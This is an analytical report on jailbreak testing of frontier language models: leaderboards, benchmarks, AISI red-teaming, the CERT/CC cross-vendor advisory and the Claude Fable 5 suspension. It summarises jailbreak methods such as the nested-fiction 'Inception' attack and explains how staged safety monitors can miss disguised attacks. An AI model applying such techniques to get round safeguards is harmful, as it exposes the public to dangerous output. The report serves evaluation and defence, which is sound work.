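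Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models this way in June and July 2026: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. They used 360 harmful goals, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests that are dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

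The researchers built 1,500 variants from their 67 mostly public techniques. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. Each variant went to the model as a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up.

They also sent each of the 360 goals ten times without a jailbreak. Grok answered 15 goals at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Nearly all the later successes therefore depended on the attacks.

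The table counts universal jailbreaks, meaning variants that worked on at least 75% of the goals in at least one field.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

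These counts are for each model separately, but they imply a large overlap. Grok and Gemini received the same 500 expert variants. Since 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, at least $385 + 231 - 500 = 116$ were universal on both. Some of the 116 may work for chemistry on one model and for cyberattacks on the other, but they are still direct evidence of a weakness that products from two developers share. The counts for random variants don't show whether any were universal on both models, because all 18 of Gemini's could be among Grok's 63, or none.

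Timm and colleagues measured each technique's effect by comparing the success rates of variants with and without it. Three techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini across the fields of harm. Three others they report had mixed effects, depending on the model and the field. They withheld the techniques' names from the public report, so ordinary operators cannot test their own products against the three that worked on both models. Governments, safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version.

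The red-teamer relied on a few effective techniques. The ten combinations of model and field ranked almost the same by average success rate for the expert variants as for the random ones (rank correlation 0.93). Timm and colleagues infer that expertise improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed. The correlation shows that the same fields were weak in both searches, but different techniques could have produced the successes in each.

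### What a score of zero means

If none of 1,000 random variants succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the share of universal ones is 0.3%. The techniques combine into more than 100 million variants, so more than 300,000 could still be universal. A fixed test can therefore miss many working attacks that use only the techniques it covers, and it provides no evidence about other techniques. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that query a product repeatedly and adapt to its answers, which they consider especially effective against the most robust models.

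The judge also adds some uncertainty. Its 23.6% miss rate is based on replies from Grok 4.3 and Gemini. The validation sample also included 200 replies from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, but none was a real jailbreak, so the judge's miss rate for those developers' models is unknown.

The $14,000 figure mainly reflects how far the search went. The same lower bound, $14,200, appears for every combination of model and field in which the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. An attacker who searches differently could pay much less.

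FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also overstates the results. It says the $58 attack on Grok drew harmful information from every field tested. In the technical report, however, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

The announcement gives a cost of $24 per jailbreak found for cyber threats on Grok, the lowest of any field. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a single universal jailbreak, counting near-duplicates for less. On that measure, cyber is the most expensive of the four fields in which they found universal jailbreaks on Grok, at $206. A cluster of similar cyber jailbreaks could explain some of the difference. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting they tried, so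 the comparison between models is much more reliable than any single cost estimate.

The FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with these results, turns the test into a requirement. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered form of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get dangerous help from it. Grok and Gemini do not meet it. Timm and colleagues argue that a model that fails lacks defences its competitors already run, but that passing does not show a model is secure. To find shared weaknesses, an operator still has to compare the lists of jailbreak variants that worked on each model.

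### Weaknesses behind a filter

Some providers reject a request before the model writes anything. Timm and colleagues measured how often this happened to the plain requests. This table shows those rates, averaged over the two kinds of goal, alongside the estimated cost of finding and confirming one universal jailbreak.

| Field | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: plain requests blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: plain requests blocked |
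|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | None found | 82% | None found | 99% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

Biology is the only field in which both providers blocked most plain requests, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak. The providers' filters may well explain why the search failed. If so, the underlying models could be as vulnerable to jailbreaks in biology as in chemistry.

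Blocking cannot explain all of the results, though. SpaceXAI's filter stopped 39% of the plain chemistry requests, yet chemistry was still the easiest field to attack on Grok. OpenAI blocked only 8% of the explosives requests to GPT-5.6 Sol before generation, and no variant was universal there either. The model's training or a later safeguard must have stopped those attacks. Anthropic blocked every plain request in all five fields, so outsiders have little evidence about the weights of Claude Fable 5.

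A developer can avoid this problem by testing its model with the filters off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which attackers from internal red-teaming exercises adapt over a conversation. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted these attacks about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls the results directional because it is still changing the test. They suggest that an operator should not expect much more resistance from the new weights alone, and that any large improvement comes from the production safeguards.

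### The same request with and without an attack

A high success rate under attack may only mean that a model answers harmful requests anyway. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, addressed this for MLCommons, an association that develops industry benchmarks. Their design sends each request plainly, then sends it again inside a jailbreak, and uses the same judge for both. The result is the Resilience Gap,

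$$\text{RG}=\text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{NVR}_{\text{attack}},$$

where NVR is the share of replies that do not violate the safety standard. If 98% of replies are acceptable without an attack and 83% with one, the gap is 15 percentage points.

Maple and colleagues applied this design to eight open-weight systems. The three small ones are Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The other five are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. To avoid picking systems by hand, they ranked candidates by monthly downloads and took at most one per company in each size class.

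All eight models came from the catalogue of Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, so the test did not cover the filters that developers add to their own products. The benchmark excludes closed products for now, partly because their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing.

The prompts began as 264 plain requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. Twelve attacks transformed them, but the results exclude one attack that the judge could not handle properly. Attacks raised the average share of unsafe replies by 7.6 points, from 11.1% to 18.7%. The average increase was about 21 points for the three small systems, which implies that it was roughly zero for the five larger ones.

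Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe replies with the jailbreaks than without them. The models may have detected the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to interpret the transformed requests. The judge may also have failed to interpret their answers. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Attacks increased unsafe replies most for the harms that systems refuse most reliably when asked plainly. Unsafe replies rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crime and from 3.7% to 17.9% for weapons of mass harm. Role-play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that ask for the answer inside a fixed structure did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the wording were between 12.0% and 14.9%.

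Those averages don't show whether a weakness is shared. A rate of about 36% could come from eight systems that each fail 36% of the time, or from three that fail 90% of the time and five that fail 3%. MLCommons withholds each system's results by type of attack and type of harm because it cannot yet attach margins of error to them. Withholding them is defensible, since they could mislead buyers and help attackers, but they are the results most needed to screen for shared weaknesses.

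### How uncertain the benchmark is

Maple and colleagues report that their judge passed 16.4% of violating replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable ones. At those rates, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of replies in the benchmark, even if every reply were acceptable. The measured shares were only 11.1% and 18.7%. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore have been much lower in the benchmark than in its validation set of 859 replies to attacks built from only 15 requests, so the published error rates cannot be used to correct the benchmark results.

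The judge may also be less reliable on replies to jailbreaks than on replies to plain requests. Replies to jailbreaks are often encoded, fictional or oddly formatted, and Maple and colleagues say they are harder for both people and automated judges to assess. If the judge raises more false alarms on these replies, part of the 7.6-point gap is judge error.

The human labels are another limitation. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies and agreed well on the final verdict (reliability 0.88), but one person labelled almost all the rest.

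The benchmark gives no sampling intervals for its rates, but readers can calculate some. Each type of harm has 192 plain replies (24 requests to each of eight systems), so the 1.6% rate for violent crime is three unsafe replies. If the replies were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate would be 0.5% to 4.5%. They are not fully independent, because all eight systems received the same 24 requests. The rise to 16.7% is too large to be explained by the small sample, but a difference of two or three points between types of harm could easily be chance.

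The average gap fell from 19.8 points in the 2025 version to 7.6. The systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the versions, so the fall is not evidence that models became safer.

### What specialists find in a few hours

At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, experts adapt their attacks to each product. They look for a universal jailbreak that keeps working through a long harmful process. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that they jailbroke one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

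Protection also varied within one model, which took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Among the latest models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. AISI had broken every model it tried. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) describes the same pattern in AISI's December 2025 trends report.

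Davies attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards rather than to more intelligent models. In data from an attack competition, models' scores on a capability benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. Operators should therefore not assume that upgrading to a more capable model removes the vulnerability to an old family of jailbreaks.

AISI's work on OpenAI's models shows how much a fixed set can miss. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. Timm and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, but none of their 1,500 variants was universal in any field.

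Adaptive attacks probably explain much of the difference. The multi-step tasks, which the fixed test did not include, may also explain much of it. The two groups may also have faced different safeguards, because OpenAI updated its system after AISI reported the jailbreak. AISI could not confirm how effective the final version was because the version it received had a configuration problem.

Tests of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show a similar contrast. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card, says that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model apparently did as well as before on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added mitigations. Within days of the launch, FAR.AI ran its fixed set on the model and found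 nothing. If Penligent's summary is right, a product can pass a test of public techniques even though specialists broke it repeatedly shortly before.

These times do not form a trend. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on the team's experience, the tools it already has and the field of harm. Seven hours for one model and six for a later one do not mean that safeguards got worse. It is also unclear from these accounts whether a jailbreak that AISI developed on one company's model worked on another's, so they show that each product was vulnerable but not that the products shared a vulnerability.

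### Results for a product that has changed

A product's name does not identify which version of a model a tester attacked. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, people who used them in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work still got the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes the two by month. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, so its result applies to the July version. Someone who reads the leaderboard and then opens ChatGPT may be using different weights from those FAR.AI tested.

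OpenAI announced that change, but a provider can also alter a filter or system prompt without telling anyone. An outsider would notice only if answers to a fixed set of prompts shifted.

An update can also fix a vulnerability in one field but not in others. Ten of the expert variants were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A tester who rechecked only biology would have concluded that the update had fixed the model.

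Every test record needs the date, the exact version and the interface. When a provider announces an update, the tester should repeat the attacks that worked and a sample of those that failed, since new weights can introduce vulnerabilities as well as fix them. Retesting may be impossible if the product is withdrawn. Maple and colleagues lost two of their ten chosen systems when Together AI changed its catalogue shortly after they selected them.

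### Finding jailbreak families in real use

Fixed tests cover only documented attack techniques. New families of attacks first appear after deployment, when a researcher reports one or an attacker tries it on a live product. OpenAI says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. To learn whether other systems share the weakness, a developer must also try the attack on its other models and on products with different configurations. The overview in OpenAI's card does not mention this step.

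Some developers run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks that meet stated conditions. A submission usually includes a prompt that works, which makes it easier to check than a complaint from a user. But researchers look for the jailbreaks that earn a payment, so a programme that pays only for universal jailbreaks in biology will receive few reports about fraud. The lack of reports is not evidence that fraud safeguards are strong.

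Some people who find a jailbreak never report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper describes reporting channels that differ between laboratories and confidentiality agreements that prevent publication. Probing for harmful answers also breaks developers' usage rules, and legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Independent researchers therefore have reason to stay silent, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how many jailbreaks outsiders know.

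Monitoring does not depend on anyone reporting a problem. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, OpenAI's real-time monitor for GPT-5.6 has two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cyber topics, and a slower model then checks whether a reply breaks the rules. This saves computing time, but the second stage checks only what the first passes on. If each stage catches 90% of a family's conversations and their misses are independent, together they catch 81%.

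OpenAI uses automated systems to search for unsafe patterns across conversations. These can catch an attacker who splits a harmful project into requests that each look harmless.

A large volume of traffic can make up for a weak detector, as long as the detector's misses are random. If it catches just 2% of the conversations that use a particular family of attacks, it has a 98% chance of catching at least one of 200 such conversations. But if the attacks disguise their topic so well that the first classifier never recognises it, 200,000 conversations are no more likely to reveal the family than 200. Although monitoring is good at finding variations on known attacks, it is poor at finding the new families that a developer most needs to know about.

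### From flagged conversations to a family

A developer with thousands of flagged conversations has to group them before it can draw conclusions about families. OpenAI's overview does not explain how the company does this, so the procedure here comes from general methods, not documented practice. Software first groups prompts that are similar in wording or meaning. A reviewer then reads a sample from each group and decides whether the prompts use the same technique, because similar prompts may share only a topic. Finally, the developer replays a few prompts from each group on a range of configurations and applies a decision rule to the results.

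The replay matters because a flag records an attempt, which may have failed everywhere. A developer should also count the separate users and products in each group before counting conversations, since one person can produce many flags. Suppose one group has 600 flagged conversations, all from one person working on one product, and another has 50 from 40 people on 12 products. The smaller group is the better candidate for a shared vulnerability.

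Developers can also use past traffic to predict how an unreleased model will behave. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and used an automatic judge to label the results. It forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. To check the method, OpenAI ran the same simulation for GPT-5.5 and compared the estimated rates with that model's actual rates. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

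The method suits common problems better than rare attacks. If a jailbreak family appears in one turn in a million, a developer needs about three million sampled turns for a 95% chance of including at least one. The simulation reuses the user's messages from old conversations, so it leaves out attackers who would have changed tactics in response to the new model. It also excludes conversations with images and conversations from users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. OpenAI tested for changes at a significance level of 0.1 with no correction for multiple comparisons, so testing ten categories with no real change would produce one false signal on average.

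Developers can also attack their own products continuously. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and says it will continue this testing during deployment. One of its tools, GPT-Red, is a model that learns new attacks by practising against other models. OpenAI describes it as particularly strong at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a target model reads. This kind of search can find attacks that no user has tried yet, but it will favour the kinds that the attacking model is good at.

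A developer with two independent sources of discoveries can estimate how many families both have missed. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by seeing how many they catch twice. If monitoring finds $n_1$ families, outside reports find $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose monitoring finds 40 families of jailbreaks, reports bring in 15, and 10 appear in both. The capture-recapture method estimates a total of 60 (40 × 15 / 10). The developer knows of 45, so about 15 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because detectors and researchers are both more likely to find conspicuous jailbreaks, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate.

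Outsiders cannot make this estimate for GPT-5.6. The overview of its system card does not state how many jailbreaks people reported or monitoring found, how many universal jailbreaks the automated search produced, how long fixes took, or how many of the attacks worked on OpenAI's other models.

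## Case reports: cross-vendor warnings and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' products must decide whom to warn, and whoever receives the warning must decide how much to switch off. In two public cases, from April 2025 and June 2026, people made these decisions with little evidence.

### A warning about eight services

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such warnings for ordinary software since 1988. It receives reports of flaws, coordinates fixes among the affected vendors and publishes advisories. On 25 April 2025 it applied the same procedure to two jailbreaks in vulnerability note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

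David Kuzsmar reported one of them and named it "Inception". The user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then a further scenario in which the model acts as if it had no safeguards. Jacob Liddle reported the other, in which the user asks the model how it should not reply to a request, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions.

CERT/CC listed eight services as vulnerable to Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. It listed the same services, except Meta AI, for Liddle's jailbreak. Because almost identical wording worked on all of them, CERT/CC called the weakness systemic. It rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but warned that their systemic nature raised the risk of an attack.

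The note also records when CERT/CC notified each vendor and what status it assigned.

| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Inception | Liddle's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected | Unknown |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | Unknown |
| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | Unknown |

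CERT/CC had no statement from any of the six vendors marked "Unknown" for both jailbreaks. Microsoft has no entry, although Copilot is on both lists. Elsewhere in the note, CERT/CC reports that various affected vendors had sent statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreak. It published only DeepSeek's statement, so readers cannot tell which products the vendors had fixed.

DeepSeek's entry also contradicts the list of affected services, for reasons the company gave in its statement. The example it received apparently showed the model revealing "internal parameters" and a system prompt. DeepSeek replied that the model had invented both, so no real information had leaked. It considered the attack a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its safeguards.

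DeepSeek therefore disputed the classification without denying that the jailbreak worked. In the table, "Not affected" does not mean that a defence succeeded, and the six vendors marked "Unknown" are not confirmed cases.

### What a warning needs before it names a product

CERT/CC published no model versions, numbers of attempts or success rates. Naming one product doesn't take much evidence, since a single reproduced harmful output is strong evidence about one instance, as Kaur argued. But testers should also send the plain request for comparison, as MLCommons does in its benchmark. DeepSeek's objection suggests that when the supposed harm is a leak, testers also have to confirm that the leaked information is real.

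A small test would cover most of this. Suppose a coordinator sends one forbidden request to each of eight services ten times with the jailbreak and ten times without it, for 160 messages in all. If the judge wrongly scores 2% of refusals as successes, a service that always refuses has about a 0.09% chance of showing three or more successes in ten, well below the 0.6% limit from a Bonferroni correction for eight services. Three successes with the jailbreak and none without it would therefore justify naming the service, provided that the judge's errors are independent.

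Eight successes are not enough to call the weakness systemic, because CERT/CC did not state how many services the reporters had tried. Meta AI may be missing from Liddle's list because it resisted his jailbreak or because nobody tested it. If the eight services had been a random sample and the only ones tested, the formula from *Breaking the Assumptions* would put the share of vulnerable services at 63% or more with 95% confidence. But they are eight of the best-known products, and two of the successes may have the same cause, since Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models.

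The list still covers several companies that train their own models, so shared weights are unlikely to explain the whole list. Chang and colleagues found that the strongest prompts remained mostly effective on separately pretrained small models. A powerful jailbreak could therefore work on many unrelated products even if they have no single flaw in common that one fix would remove. The evidence suggests that the two jailbreaks worked widely but does not show why, and each vendor would still have to test and repair its own product.

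This is a reasonable standard of evidence for a notice that asks vendors to check their products, since a false alarm means a few hours of testing for each vendor. Withdrawing a product should require much stronger evidence.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

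Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that everyone lost access because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
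|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | – |
| 12 June | The government issues the order and Anthropic suspends both models | 0 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | 14 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls | 18 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 | 19 |

Both reported durations are therefore correct. The controls lasted 18 days, the figure given in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and the model was unavailable to the public for 19 days. Customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore access there as quickly as possible.

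The order's legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, according to *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software also faced an interruption, even if all their staff were US citizens.

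The government cited national security. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details of the concern, but that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. He did not describe the jailbreak. Public information about what the jailbreak could do therefore comes mainly from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that it was minor.

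According to that account, researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work and that its filter blocked such work only because the company had set a wide safety margin. According to a summary of its June statement, *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), the company also warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new model releases.

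Anthropic supported its reply by testing other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which it considers less capable, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tried eight models on the exploit, and all of them could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

### Withdrawing a product over one technique

If those tests are sound, the suspension prevented very little of the reported harm, because an attacker could have got the same output from other models. The tests also make it harder to say what the weakness was. If Opus 4.8 answers such requests by design, the output is normal behavior for that model and a jailbreak only on Fable 5. If the other models complied only when given the same technique, the weakness was a vulnerability shared by models from at least three developers. Anthropic did not specify how it had prompted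 the other models.

However, the tests cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and a technique can often do more than its discoverers have tried. A more informative experiment would use the technique to have Fable 5 look for flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos 5, but it published no success rates. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the repair. This is again Anthropic's summary, and it describes the safeguards in general.

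On 12 June, three days after the launch, officials may not have known the technique's limits. Under the cost threshold for conservative rules, a small probability of severe harm can justify acting before anyone knows them. But this holds only if the action prevents the harm, and it also depends on how disruptive the action is. Suspending the model for every user and every task is far more disruptive than filtering one technique.

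Anthropic built such a filter while the models were offline. According to Anthropic, the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic could in principle have sent all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained the filter, and kept Fable 5 available for everything else. It is unclear whether the government would have accepted that.

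The order restricted who could use the models based on nationality. They were shut down for everyone because no nationality check was in place, not because of evidence about the jailbreak. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government could approve its users one organisation at a time.

The end of the suspension is equally hard to interpret. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes it to security commitments by Anthropic, which promised early access for government testers, quick notice of significant jailbreaks and staff for joint research. Anthropic had also delivered the new filter. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell which of these mattered most, so the model's return is weak evidence that officials came to see the original jailbreak as harmless.

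### Anthropic's severity scale

Officials and developers had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. After the suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

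The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

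The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to require a response, a weakness with no quick fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

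One-way adjustment prevents a developer from lowering an embarrassing score after the calculation, but the developer can still choose low scores on the axes. Capability gain matters most, because a zero there ends the scoring and puts the jailbreak at CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. One that lets a model find it today scores zero, even though the model's behaviour is essentially the same, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

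By the same reasoning, the technique from Amazon's report would probably score zero as well, if Anthropic's tests of the weaker models are right. If so, Anthropic drafted a scale on which the jailbreak that led to its own model's suspension would need no urgent response. The scale may still be sound, but this is a good reason for someone else to assign the scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the same concern about companies that maintain the scale for judging their own models. It proposes moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that OWASP project.

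The article also draws on the history of CVSS. For years, US agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which do not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. Anthropic's draft has a similar gap. It would give a jailbreak the same score on a customer-service chatbot as on an agent that controls a company's servers, where the jailbreak could do much more damage. A developer who applies the scale to a shared weakness would therefore have to adjust the priority for each deployed instance according to its tools and permissions.

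### Counting tasks or counting models

In Anthropic's draft, a technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores 0 for breadth even if it jailbreaks every model on the market, because breadth does not measure how many products a jailbreak affects.

0DIN includes the number of products in its score. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out the formula

$$\text{score}=10\,(0.25\,B_V+0.15\,B_M+0.3\,R+0.3\,F),$$

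where $B_V$, the vendor blast radius, is the share of vendors affected, and $B_M$, the model blast radius, is the share of models affected. $R$ is the share of subjects to which a user can redirect the technique, and $F$ is the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has a fidelity of 80%. Its score is 6.95.

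The two invented jailbreaks below show how far the scales can diverge.

| | One task on every model | Every task on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors affected | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Models affected | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Redirection to other subjects, $R$ | 0 | 1 |
| Fidelity, $F$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0DIN score | 6.4 | 6.05 |
| Anthropic's breadth axis | Lowest | Highest |

The jailbreak in the left column is transferable, and the one in the right column is universal. 0DIN rates them about equally. Anthropic's breadth axis separates them completely and ranks the universal one higher, even though it poses no threat to other developers.

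Capability gain could further lower the score of a shared weakness, because Anthropic measures that gain against widely available tools, including other AI models. If a jailbreak makes ten competing models give the same dangerous help, each developer could claim that its own model adds nothing beyond the other nine and give the problem a low score. To avoid this, reviewers would have to compare the jailbroken model with other models whose safeguards are working. Reviewers could also use their discretion to raise the level, though Anthropic does not list spread across vendors as a reason to do so.

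0DIN's blast radius depends on which products the tester includes. If the tester in 0DIN's example added a sixth vendor whose only model resisted the jailbreak, the vendor share would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 and the model share from 0.70 to 0.64. The score would drop from 6.95 to about 6.60, even though the jailbreak had not changed. The model share can also count one weakness several times if some of the ten models share weights. 0DIN counts the vendor share more heavily than the model share, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

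0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents the score as a way to rank jailbreaks by priority. In a later post, 0DIN reports using it to sort hundreds of submissions to its bounty programme each month. This is a documented practice of recording how widely a jailbreak spreads, but it produces a ranking. The formula has no confidence interval and no threshold for counting a vulnerability as shared.

### The Frontier Model Forum's first framework

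In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to CVSS. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework covers cybersecurity.

Kumari's *Explained* lists the framework's four factors. Capability gain keeps its name, but breadth has become capability scope, ease of weaponization ease of deployment, and discoverability ease of discovery. An industry association that includes OpenAI now backs the framework. Anthropic had not named OpenAI as a partner in the summer draft.

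The change from breadth to scope may matter more than the other new names. Kumari describes scope as how broad or powerful the newly available capability is. If the Forum's reviewers apply it that way, a jailbreak that allows one very dangerous task could score high on scope, though it would score low on breadth under Anthropic's draft. The same power could also be counted under capability gain, so reviewers would need to keep the two factors separate.

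The four factors, as Kumari describes them, do not include how many models or vendors a jailbreak affects, so two developers could give the same jailbreak the same rating without learning that it works on both their products. The factors also do not cover what a jailbroken model can access in a particular deployment. Microsoft, a member of the Forum, advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone.

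The Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The framework's ratings are therefore better treated as a provisional aid to discussion than as a reason to withdraw a product.

### How a finding reaches the other developers

The Forum also has a channel for its members to exchange findings. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* dates the announcement of an information-sharing agreement to 28 March 2025, four weeks before CERT/CC published its note. A progress update followed in February 2026 and a paper on information sharing and incident response in May.

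The agreement could work well when one member finds a jailbreak that another needs to know about, but it leaves some companies out. Of the eight services in CERT/CC's note, five belong to companies that the Forum or Kumari names as members: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither names DeepSeek, Mistral or X. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel, because outsiders cannot judge whether it works.

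The Fable 5 case doesn't provide an answer either. Amazon, which found the jailbreak, had joined the Forum in 2024 and was a Glasswing partner of Anthropic. Anthropic's account begins with the government learning of Amazon's report and leaves out whether Amazon had sent it to Anthropic beforehand.

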